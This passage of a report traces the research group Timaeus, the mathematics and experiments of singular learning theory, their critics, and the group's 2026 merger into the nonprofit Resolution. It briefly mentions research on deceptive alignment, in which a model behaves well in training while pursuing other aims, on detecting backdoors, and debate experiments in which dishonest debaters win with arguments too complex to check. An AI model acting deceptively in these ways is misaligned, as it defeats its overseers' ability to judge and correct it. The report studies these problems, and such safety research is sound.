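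However, the old arrangement had given the agenda a second source of support. If Timaeus had run out of money in October 2024, Murfet would have kept his salary and could have kept working on SLT with his students. Tenure exists partly to let academics pursue ideas that nobody wants to fund. After the move, his income came from the same grants as everyone else's, mostly from Coefficient Giving. If that funder had stopped supporting theoretical work, both the nonprofit and its research director's income could have been at risk.

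The move probably made Murfet's departure less likely but more damaging if it happened. Timaeus had met its need for a senior researcher by getting more time from the one it already had, which tied its agenda more closely to him. A second person of similar standing would have reduced this dependence, as would a Melbourne group that continued its own SLT research under someone else.

He kept some links with universities. In November 2025 he helped organise a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney, which still listed him as affiliated with the University of Melbourne. He may hold an honorary position there, or the listing may be out of date.

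### Attempts to widen the base

In its launch announcement, Timaeus described the whole field as short of senior researchers and people able to mentor others, and promised to spend part of its time bringing established scientists into alignment. In early 2024 it reported a shortage of its own: "We're currently bottlenecked on senior researchers who can set research directions and lead projects."

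Timaeus began its outreach before its official launch. The founders held a four-day workshop in Amsterdam in September 2023 with collaborators at the university there, and planned a hackathon in Melbourne for October. In November they brought academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan to a week-long conference in Oxford. In a two-day programme that followed, Timaeus introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems in part of its agenda. Of these activities, this programme best suited the bottleneck, because it offered established scientists problems they could lead on themselves.

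Most of the other work reached people earlier in their careers. Timaeus mentored newcomers through MATS and two similar programmes, Athena and ERA. It released a free software package for estimating the local learning coefficient, with introductory notebooks, and planned a graduate course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne for late 2024. Its staff gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. This work could increase the number of people able to do the research, but Timaeus needed senior people within months, and a research assistant or student usually takes years to become able to choose problems for a whole group.

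Some of those who learned the methods took them to other institutions. Carroll became a researcher at the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian nonprofit, where he builds tools for AI safety assurance with SLT. Edmund Lau, one of the Melbourne doctoral students on the original list of collaborators, joined the AI Security Institute and took a leading role in its call for research on learning theory. These moves made the agenda less dependent on one employer but did less to reduce its dependence on Murfet, because both men came from Melbourne and, according to the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, Timaeus partly funds Carroll's post.

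Better evidence of independence would be researchers with no such ties who took up the ideas for their own purposes. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gave one example in a comment on the 2024 funding request. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had started its own work on how networks change during training, and Gleave thought Timaeus deserved some credit for making the approach popular. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from an office FAR.AI ran, so he was not a neutral observer. By his description, EleutherAI had adopted the general idea of studying development, which a team can do without SLT. Hoogland's closing report from August 2026 describes a closer match, in which someone outside Timaeus had independently proposed and completed a project much like the abandoned backdoor detector, using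 a measure closely related to the LLC.

Gleave's comment also shows that some support for Timaeus rested on confidence in its team rather than in SLT. He said that he did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether it would work, and that he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. But he was impressed by how quickly the founders had built a capable team, and he expected them to notice and move on if the theory turned out to be a dead end. Such support would help Timaeus outlast a failure of its agenda, but it would not help SLT, which would then need people elsewhere who still wanted to work on it.

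## Singular learning theory: what the work demands and who can do it

SLT could continue without Timaeus only if other people could do the work. Using Watanabe's theorems requires knowing the relevant mathematics, and estimating the quantities in them for a real network also requires software, computing power and experience with sampling methods. Deciding which measurements would make AI safer requires a different kind of judgement, and fewer people have tried to do it.

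### Watanabe's formula

A network's loss measures how badly it predicts the data, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Classical statistics assumes that enough data will single out one best setting of the parameters. This assumption fails for neural networks, but Watanabe's main result holds without it. His result approximates the free energy, a Bayesian score that is lower for models, or regions of one model's parameters, that better account for the data.

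F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

- F_n is the free energy after n training examples.
- w* is the best parameter setting in the region, and L_n(w*) is the average loss per example at that setting. Multiplying by n gives the total loss.
- λ is the learning coefficient, which measures complexity. For a region around one trained network, it is the LLC.
- m is the multiplicity, a whole number of 1 or more. It makes a small correction where several equally flat sets of parameters cross.
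- log is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out terms that stay roughly constant as n grows.

The first term is lower for solutions that fit the data well, and the second is higher for complex ones. To find λ, mathematicians measure the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks like ε to the power λ, and that power is called the learning coefficient.

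In a model with a single parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. The second is ten times as long because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum.

With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2, so the complexity term is about 4.6 for w² and 2.3 for w⁴. The multiplicity is 1 in both cases, so the last term is zero. If both solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning gives the flatter one, w⁴, roughly ten times the probability.

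A better fit can outweigh the complexity penalty. Suppose the more complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, its total loss is lower by 1.0, which is less than its extra complexity penalty of 1.7, so the simpler solution has the better score. With 10,000 examples, its total loss is lower by 10 and the extra penalty is only 2.3, so the more complex solution has the better score. The change happens at a little under 1,900 examples. In SLT, such a switch from one region of the parameters to another is a phase transition.

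In *Math for AI safety* (2026), Levine uses SLT as one of several topics to recruit mathematicians with no experience of the field. There are plenty of calculations for them to do, because exact values of λ are known only for fairly simple models. The general method simplifies the set of best parameters through repeated changes of coordinates, and *Dead Directions* (2026) describes it as impractical for typical neural networks. Aoyagi, who has published with Watanabe, has worked out λ for several families of small networks since 2005. Recent additions include upper bounds for three-layer networks, in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), and a procedure for models with two parameters, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026). Mathematicians need training in algebraic geometry to do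 this work, but they can do it outside Timaeus and without a large computer.

### Estimating the coefficient for a real network

For larger networks, researchers estimate the LLC with a method that Lau, Murfet and three colleagues published in August 2023. It has five steps.

1. Take the trained parameters w* and record the average loss there.
2. Sample other parameter settings nearby. The usual technique repeats ordinary training steps, but adds random noise to each step and a pull back towards w*.
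3. Average the loss over the sampled settings.
4. Subtract the loss at w*, which leaves the average increase.
5. Multiply the increase by nβ, where n is again the number of examples. The researcher chooses β, which controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with a low loss.

The estimate is nβ × (average sampled loss − L_n(w*)), and it gives the right answer for the two simple losses above. With nβ = 100 and a pull too weak to matter, the average increase in loss is 0.005 for w² and 0.0025 for w⁴. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.5 and 0.25.

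The Python package devinterp reduces this procedure to one function call. The user supplies a trained network and its data, and the function runs the sampling and returns the estimate. A second function reports the average and spread for each sampling run, which helps users notice when the runs disagree. The user still has to choose the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of samples. An early version of DevInterp's documentation, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, warned, "Don't expect things to work on a first attempt."

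In its first months, Timaeus reported accurate estimates for networks of up to 100 million parameters. These were deep linear networks, a simplified type for which the true value is known. In its later review of 2024, Timaeus said that a few hundred samples were often enough for consistent results even in much larger models. Its rule of thumb was that anyone able to train a model can also sample around it. By that rule, a university group can study modest models, but only AI companies and well-funded laboratories can work on the largest ones.

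A consistent estimate may still be wrong, and there is usually no exact value to compare it with. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that nobody has proved the sampling converges in these conditions. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that it failed in practice on the language model Pythia-1B. Under the standard settings, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the same network. When the samples were pulled toward the original weights strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little besides the pull.

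A newcomer can therefore get a number from devinterp quickly but may have trouble telling whether to believe it. Judging that takes experience, and for several years most people who had it worked at Timaeus or in Murfet's group at Melbourne.

### What the experiments found

The founding hope was that networks acquire important structure in abrupt phase transitions. Hoogland and colleagues tested this in early 2024 on two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with 3 million parameters, and the other, with 50,000, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They tracked the LLC throughout training and looked for points where its behaviour changed.

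Both networks developed in distinct stages. In the language model, different stages matched different patterns in text, such as which word tends to follow another or how a sequence that appeared earlier continues. The LLC revealed some boundaries between stages that were invisible in the loss. But the changes were not always fast when measured in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them developmental stages instead of phase transitions. It also stopped expecting all structure to form this way. This was a concession, because gradual changes are harder to watch for than sudden ones. Timaeus still claims that enough of the important structure forms in stages to make them worth studying.

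In a 2025 follow-up that came closer to the trade-off in Watanabe's formula, Carroll, Murfet and colleagues trained transformers on a limited set of regression problems. With an intermediate number of problems to learn, the networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with one specialised to the problems they had seen. As in the worked example, the later solution fitted the training data better but was more complex, with a higher LLC. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to systems that learn by trial and error, and saw the LLC rise in steps as performance improved in a simple grid world.

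Timaeus then moved from observing networks to changing them, using a tool called susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a property of a trained network would respond to a small change in its training data. Researchers estimate it from the same kind of samples as the LLC, by checking whether the property and the loss on the relevant data rise and fall together. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the calculation, choosing the change they wanted in a small transformer and working out how to reweight the training data to produce it. This steered the network towards one of two bracket-matching algorithms that would both have fitted the original data.

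In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and they tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, even wrong ones. This model's training data was 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each pair would affect performance on a benchmark, then reweighted all the pairs and retrained the model.

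Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hardest questions, where the wrong answer had the more impressive style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easiest, where style favored the right answer. Overall accuracy barely changed. As a side effect, accuracy dropped by 44 points on the easy version of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs' original weights recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

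The experiment showed that a method from SLT could do something useful in a model of practical size, but the method's advantage over simpler ones is less clear. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, followed by retraining, while a competing method that needs no training had achieved a similar gain on another model. The reweighting was also much larger than the small changes the theory covers, so the theory did not guarantee that it would work. The most distinctive result was that the same weights worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on the hard questions. The gain was only 2.8 points on a model from another family.

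Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, provided the most thorough outside test. They first disabled or altered parts of Pythia-1B and observed the effect, to identify which parts match brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss for 144 components at 154 points in training. If SLT works as its supporters hope, a component should become more tightly constrained as it becomes more important to the task.

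This happened to a moderate extent, with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The measure was also the ordinary curvature of the loss, which statisticians used long before anyone applied SLT to neural networks. Ji and colleagues found some information beyond this, including signs of which components work together. Their results support the general link between geometry and function but leave open how much SLT adds to older measurements that need less computation.

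### Who writes the papers

Authorship is a rough measure of who can do this research. The table includes the papers listed on the community's website, Developmental Interpretability, whose list runs from August 2023 to January 2026, and later papers on SLT with at least one author at Timaeus or Resolution. Each paper counts once, in the year it first appeared, so the table excludes a workshop version of the 2024 stages paper. It also excludes blog posts.

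A paper counts as outside work if it calculates a learning coefficient or uses a tool that Timaeus helped develop, and neither its authorship nor how it discusses Timaeus's work suggests a connection to Timaeus. This test could miss personal ties.

| Year | Timaeus-linked papers | With Murfet as an author | Different first authors | Outside papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 | 0 |
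| 2024 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 11 | 1 |
| 2026, to November | 7 | 6 (86%) | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 17 (71%) | 16 | 9 |

The figures for 2026 and for outside papers are minimums. The search for outside papers probably missed more in the earlier years, so at least part of the increase in that column is an artefact of the search.

Sixteen people have led at least one of the 24 papers. Murfet was first author of only one, but he is an author of 17, usually in the last position, where a supervisor's name normally goes. Most of the people who can run the experiments and write up the results have therefore done so with him, even though the research looks secure by the truck factor because every paper has at least one other author.

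The main exceptions are from 2025, when five papers did not have Murfet as an author. Hoogland was an author of at least three of them, including one on testing sampling methods and one that introduced the Bayesian influence function. This function estimates how much a training example affects a network's behaviour, using samples like those for the LLC. So Timaeus had a second line of research that did not need Murfet as an author. That line is less visible in 2026, when Murfet is an author of six of the seven papers (86%), although with so few papers, two more without him would lower his share to 67%.

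Hoogland also spoke publicly more often than Murfet. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists seven recorded talks and interviews from 2025, five with him and two with Murfet. Timaeus therefore had at least two people whom outsiders might recognise, which could help its credibility.

Three of the seven outside papers from 2026 continue the older tradition of exact calculation. Two are the papers on three-layer networks and two-parameter models. The third, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026), finds the coefficient for certain points in networks built from polynomials. The two earlier papers in the table, Aoyagi's on deep linear networks and one by Drton and colleagues on factor analysis, belong to the same tradition. Mathematicians were doing such calculations long before Timaeus existed, so they would probably continue if it closed.

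The other four, including the study by Ji and colleagues, use or test tools that came from Timaeus and its collaborators. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the LLC to study grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the Bayesian influence function to look for signs that a model is processing an input unusually. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) studies how individual training examples shape a model and uses the same function as a second check.

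These last two are good evidence of independence, because both use the influence function for purposes that don't depend on whether SLT succeeds as an approach to alignment. Murfet was not an author of the paper that introduced that function. SLT's ideas have also reached economics, where *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) cites three Timaeus-linked papers, including the one that introduced the LLC.

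Susceptibilities have spread less far. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used them without Murfet to predict which training data would best teach a 15-million-parameter transformer about connected paths on a lattice. Retraining confirmed the prediction. The work took place at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but Hitchcock has since joined Resolution, so the table lists the paper as Timaeus-linked. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) is outside work that discusses susceptibilities but doesn't share their method. It changes how a network trains and observes what happens when training continues, whereas susceptibilities rely on samples taken around a fixed network.

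### What became of the 2024 proposals

The count covers only finished work. In its closing report, Timaeus (2026) gave the outcome of each of the four projects it had proposed to Manifund donors in 2024. These outcomes show what happened to ideas it could not pursue fully.

The test of how a model reaches its answers grew into a larger study, which Timaeus never published. The project became less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas, such as item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Some of what remained went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which connects the LLC to how far a network can be compressed. The paper's proof is about the length of a description of the data, and its experiments used language models with up to 6.9 billion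 parameters.

The outside project that resembled Timaeus's abandoned backdoor detector succeeded using the Bayesian influence function. Timaeus did not name the project, but it may be *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which fits the description.

Another proposal concerned deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims. Timaeus wanted to know whether training favours such models because they are simpler in some sense. The conceptual part became a position paper in 2025, and the applied part led to the work on reward models. This research was still under way in August 2026.

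Timaeus replaced the study of very long prompts with work on a related question. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. This technique has so far been demonstrated only in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where it did better than the standard method on some tasks and worse on others. The paper is not in the table because it doesn't use SLT.

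Outsiders continued parts of two projects, and Timaeus kept the one most closely tied to the alignment problem. Murfet co-wrote the position paper and both papers on patterning. The outside work is encouraging for production, but only the backdoor detector used a tool from the agenda, for a purpose that Timaeus had proposed and could not fund. The other work used item response theory, which does not draw on SLT, so it would help AI safety without continuing this agenda.

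### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, who had attended the Berkeley summit, challenged the theory's relevance in November 2023, a month after Timaeus launched. Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or perform well on data they have not seen.

Skalse argues that SLT's theorems apply too widely to explain why some learning machines generalise well and others badly. He described a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. It has more parameters than it needs and meets SLT's other conditions, so the theorems hold for it. But whether it predicts new data well depends on which polynomials its parameters make easy to express, and on whether the true pattern is one of them. Someone could rearrange the parameters to favour different polynomials, and the theorems would still hold.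 In Skalse's view, SLT leaves out the factors that would explain the difference in generalisation.

The worked example above has the same limitation. A low λ means that a solution takes up a lot of room in parameter space, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the solution with the most room matches the world.

One commenter on Skalse's post questioned the example because many parameter settings produce the zero function and many others produce a particular non-zero polynomial, so it is not obvious which has the lower learning coefficient (λ) and counts as simpler. The comment is fair, because intuition is a poor guide to λ, but it does not answer the main objection. Even after someone calculated λ, what counts as simple for the model might not match the data.

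Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, offered a partial defence of SLT. He accepted that it did not yet explain everything people wanted it to, such as generalisation from limited data, and suggested that Skalse should have said so at the beginning. But he thought that Skalse's preferred alternative also studied singular models and could count as part of SLT, and that researchers could investigate how it related to the learning coefficient. On this view, the criticism shows that SLT is unfinished but gives no reason to abandon it.

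Dmitry Vaintrob later raised a separate problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He agreed that Watanabe's approximation becomes exact as the number of examples goes to infinity. But with the amount of data real networks have, the error could be enormous, because it may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The approximation also requires perfectly flat directions in the loss, and those in a real network may be only nearly flat.

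Another gap is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Levine calls the connection between the two a central open question. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there was little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to tend towards the solutions that SLT favours, but evidence is growing that they do. The paper develops a theory of how noisy training moves among solutions that fit equally well, though the theory does not yet cover networks with some common building blocks, including activation functions whose graphs have sharp corners.

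Timaeus's first progress report recommended Skalse's post and the discussion below it, while making clear that Timaeus had not supported the post. Timaeus responded to the criticism more substantially with experiments. The developmental stages and the switch between regression methods both suggest that SLT's quantities describe something real in networks trained by gradient descent, but they do not show why those networks generalise.

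The experimental part of the defence came almost entirely from Timaeus and Murfet's collaborators, at least until 2026. Someone who doubted the theory in 2024 had to rely on tests by people who had built their careers or their organisation on it. The theoretical part came from a wider group, including Forré, who had his own academic position. He may not have been a complete outsider, though, because Timaeus had run a workshop with collaborators at his university two months before Skalse's post. By late 2026, sceptics could also turn to the study by Ji and colleagues, who had no evident stake in the answer and reported both a real correlation and its limits.

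## Timaeus joins Resolution in 2026

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus stopped running an organisation devoted to SLT and helped found Resolution, where SLT is one of several research lines. Geoffrey Irving, formerly Chief Scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads the research. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving the institute to move back to California for family reasons. He planned to start a nonprofit that would try many approaches to alignment at once, because "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work".

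Irving had also changed his mind about where such work belongs. When he left DeepMind in 2023, he thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company, because it would have access to the newest models. After two years outside, he called this "a bad take" because safety teams in companies tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies.

### The launch and what became of Timaeus

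Four of the seven people on the founding team came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The others, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute. According to Resolution's launch post, more researchers from Timaeus and the institute's alignment team joined them. Gietelink Oldenziel, Timaeus's other founder, is not listed as part of the founding team.

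Irving changed the organization's name from Sequent to Resolution and gave two explanations for the new name. In logic, resolution is a method of generating proofs. It is also a technique in algebraic geometry, as Resolution's note on the change pointed out, for turning a singular shape into one that is easier to analyse. Mathematicians use this technique to calculate the learning coefficient.

The founders presented Resolution as a new organisation. Clark likewise wrote in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research, that the two groups had "joined forces to form a new nonprofit". The founders have apparently not announced whether Timaeus, as a legal entity, dissolved, transferred its grants and contracts to Resolution, or continued to exist only formally.

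Timaeus has almost certainly ended as a working group. In January 2026 it was still hiring under its own name for a mostly remote team. By September, Murfet and two colleagues were publishing from Resolution addresses, and the acknowledgements of another paper referred to when three of its authors "were at Timaeus". Hoogland still used the old name in August, but only to close the 2024 Manifund project. Whether the nonprofit still legally exists would matter most if Resolution dropped SLT, because researchers would lose less time returning to it than starting another.

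### Why the founders wanted a large organisation

Several nonprofits already worked on alignment theory, but the founders thought none had changed how companies train the most advanced models. The founders doubted that small groups could do so in the next two or three years. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within that time.

Their answer is to automate much of the research. Coding agents had become good enough to run experiments by late 2025, and in 2026 an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's well-known conjecture about distances between points. In the workflow Irving describes, people choose the definitions and questions. AI models then propose conjectures, look for proofs or counterexamples, and run numerical tests. Theory suits this better than purely experimental work because researchers can check a proof and discard false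 progress early. The founders want experiments as a second check, since their proofs will describe systems much simpler than real ones.

Automation on this scale needs a lot of computing power. It also needs engineers, whom a small group of mathematicians could hardly afford. AI companies may also refuse to share their newest models with groups that cannot keep them secure. A large organisation can pay for good security once and spread the cost over all its research. The founders also expected ideas to travel faster between colleagues than between organisations. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they have time for only a handful of exchanges.

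Irving himself has explained why automation might help AI companies more than it helps alignment. A company that makes a mistake while improving capabilities can see that the model is weak and try again, but a mistake in alignment may stay hidden until the model is too powerful to correct. The founders said they were not confident automated research would work in time.

Companies have little reason to adopt a method if a simpler one works as well, and this, rather than small size, may be what held theory back. Timaeus's record gives some support to both explanations. A larger organisation could have paid for the backdoor detector, but more engineers may not give the reward-model method an advantage over cheaper ones.

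### What SLT is expected to contribute

The founders, including Murfet, wrote that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". They compared training to a machine with knobs. SLT might show which knobs to turn and when, but not the right settings, because it doesn't address how a model ought to behave.

In the reward-model experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the method could calculate weights for the training data only after the researchers had specified the change they wanted. After trying several combinations, they chose three numbers that specified a higher loss on easy questions and a lower loss on normal and hard ones.

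They also tried a finer target with fifteen numbers, one for each of five kinds of question at three levels of difficulty.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Three-number target | Fifteen-number target |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| Easy questions | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Overall, same benchmark | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| A separate benchmark | −1.4 | −4.3 |

SLT does not determine which column is better. The figures may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues used the main benchmark both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted the separate benchmark when choosing between targets.

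The founders hope that the settings will come from scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems whose work people can no longer judge alone. One version is debate, where two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving described an early test at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake, and Irving said there is still no good solution.

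SLT might help with another weakness of debate. Even if honesty is the best strategy, training could lead the models to a different one. The founders want learning theory to predict which strategies training will reach, and SLT is a reasonable candidate because it concerns which of many possible solutions a learner settles on. But any prediction would rest on the unproven connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

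This role is smaller than the one Timaeus proposed at its launch, and easier to defend because SLT no longer has to solve the whole problem. But it also means that SLT research could meet its own goals and still be of little use if nobody at Resolution or elsewhere works out the settings.

### Research directors who report to Irving

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. Timaeus expected to have up to 12 people in 2025, so an SLT group of that size would be 15% to 30% of the new organisation. A handful of research directors will report to Irving and have substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring in their own areas. The founders chose this structure to keep the strengths of small teams, including opinionated leadership and little time spent on coordination.

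Irving listed learning theory as one of six initial areas in the interview, which Reed, the host, recorded on 29 June. The others are scalable oversight, agent foundations, philosophy, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and personas (clusters of related traits in models' behaviour). The list can change depending on which directors join.

SLT is less secure than learning theory as a whole. The launch post groups it with other theories of deep learning and with computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that came from physics, so a director could drop SLT and still run a learning theory group. Murfet would be the obvious person to lead the area and is unlikely to drop SLT, but that leaves its place at Resolution depending largely on him.

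The agent foundations team provides some early evidence that the promised autonomy is real. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen wrote that he and four colleagues did not want their move to count as an endorsement of Resolution's other work. He considers efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence more important than most technical safety research, including his own. The team also plans to hire interns and junior researchers, although the founders had said they did not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. Irving accepted a team that publicly disagreed with him, but he had plenty of money at the time, and a shortage would be a harder test of the team's autonomy.

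Reed asked whether Irving would put everything into one approach if time seemed short. Irving thought not, partly because each extra dollar of computing tends to achieve less, so some of the money would do more good in other areas. He also expected people to be arguing about how much time was left until perhaps a week before someone trained a superintelligent model. And he said that researchers who are automating their own work need to know he will not suddenly fire them. He added that areas need not be equal in size, and that a few people can be enough for a useful group. This suggests that SLT could shrink a good deal without disappearing, though Irving could change his plans.

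His scientific views could work for or against SLT. When Reed asked which techniques would probably succeed, he suggested a combination of personas, scalable oversight and an understanding of how models learn. But he expects the fastest progress where the mathematics is shallow, and thinks a programme needing decades of deep theory would be in serious trouble. Watanabe has already developed much of the deep theory behind SLT, though extending it to gradient descent could take longer than the few years Irving thinks are left.

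### The $160m grant

In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of $160m from Coefficient Giving, already the main funder of Timaeus. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. The terms in Resolution's announcement are:

- $108m as a base, which includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers and shared infrastructure.
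- $52m, about a third of the total, that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs.

The founders had at first hoped to raise $100m to $150m. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement came no later than 10 July, so that conversation must have taken place by the end of May, before the public launch.

Even if the $108m base had to last four years, it would provide $27m a year, more than ten times what Timaeus had for 2025. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and university norms. The money also covers computing for AI agents and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training very large models.

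Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. The founders want to raise more money from several sources once they can show results from partly automated research. They expect much larger donations to AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Until then, SLT research at Resolution depends more on one grantmaker than it did at Timaeus, which also had several smaller funders.

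The institute had also been a useful source of outside judgement for Timaeus, because its staff could decide for themselves whether SLT deserved money or a joint project. Irving and other members of its alignment team are now colleagues of the SLT researchers, so they can no longer give an independent opinion. The institute could still fund SLT research elsewhere, and Irving still advises it.

### What SLT gains and what it risks

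If SLT had turned out to be useless for safety, Timaeus would have had to find a new purpose or close, so the people best able to find a fatal flaw in the theory had more to lose by finding one than they would at Resolution. Resolution could end the work and carry on, and its researchers could move to another area, which should make it easier for them to report bad news about their own theory. Irving wants the organisation to celebrate finding an obstacle as much as a success, and to publish both as it goes along.

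Engineers could also make calculations like the one for the reward model more efficient, and more computing power would let the researchers check more of their estimates for the sampling failures that Ji and colleagues found.

In return, SLT has to compete for spare money and engineers. Timaeus only had to choose which SLT project should get them. At Resolution, a learning theory director has to argue for SLT over debate, personas and agent foundations, and Irving has the final say. He may well judge the competing proposals better than a director who has spent years on one theory. But a mistake by him could end most of the organised work on SLT for safety, because so many of the people who do it have moved to Resolution.

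Training new people could also become harder. Timaeus took on research assistants and mentored newcomers, and some of them later led its papers. If the learning theory group follows the founders' general preference for experienced staff, it will have to hire from the few people who already know the subject or teach it to established scientists from other fields. The founders admitted that their recruiting might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere and reduce opportunities for younger ones.

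The merger therefore does more to protect the SLT researchers than to protect research on SLT. Their jobs no longer depend on one theory being right. SLT research has more resources for now, but Timaeus is no longer a separate organisation dedicated to it.

### What the SLT researchers have published since June

Wang and colleagues released the reward-model study in September 2026. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, tested SLT on programs whose inner workings the researchers already knew. Researchers can rarely be sure how a neural network works inside, so they have difficulty telling whether a measurement reflects real structure.

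Most of their experiments used finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols from left to right and switch between a few internal states. Each machine had to accept strings containing an A or a 0 and reject the others. Some machines use one set of states on the way to accepting a string and a separate set on the way to rejecting one. Others give the same answers but mix the two sets.

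Snikkers and colleagues wanted to detect this difference with susceptibilities, the tool used in the reward-model study. They gave each instruction some chance of error, which turned a fixed program into one point in a continuous space where SLT applies. They then calculated how the loss associated with each instruction would change if a particular input became more common. The result for each machine was a table with inputs as rows and instructions as columns.

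They proved that if a machine keeps its two routes separate, certain blocks of the table have rank 2 or less, meaning that every row in a block is a combination of at most two patterns. The reverse also held in the machines they tested, so they could identify from the table alone which ones kept the routes separate. They also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that ordinary curvature does not. Ji and colleagues had questioned whether SLT adds anything to older measurements. The example shows that it can in principle, but not how often it does in a large neural network.

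This SLT project also had support from outside Resolution. ARIA funded it, and Rumi Salazar worked on it at the University of Melbourne with a scholarship there. However, most of the work predates the merger.

In November Hitchcock and colleagues published their study of susceptibilities in networks that learn from physical data. Besides the lattice experiment, they trained a network to simulate particles colliding in a box. One susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions, which suggests that the measure can show when a particular ability appears. Hitchcock's later move from Melbourne gave Resolution an SLT researcher who can lead a paper without Murfet, but it left one fewer at an independent institution.

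None of the three papers shows what Resolution's money and engineers can do for SLT, because research published within five months of a merger usually began before it. The researchers also have not published a new plan for SLT. By late October, Murfet's Alignment Forum page listed only two posts since the launch, one announcing the grant and the other inviting researchers to submit papers to the Alignment Journal.

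## From the Open Agency Architecture to a government programme

The SLT researchers built an organisation around their theory, whereas davidad took his plan into a government agency. His proposal for protecting the whole world from dangerous AI had to become contracts that university groups and small companies could apply for, and it changed in the process.

### The plan in 2022 and 2023

Davidad wanted an AI system powerful enough to end what he called the acute risk period, in which somebody might build an AI that nobody could control. The system also had to avoid creating a new danger. The term "open agency" came from Drexler's earlier design in *The Open Agency Model*, where he argued that people should give important tasks to an arrangement of separate AI services under human guidance instead of to a single opaque agent.

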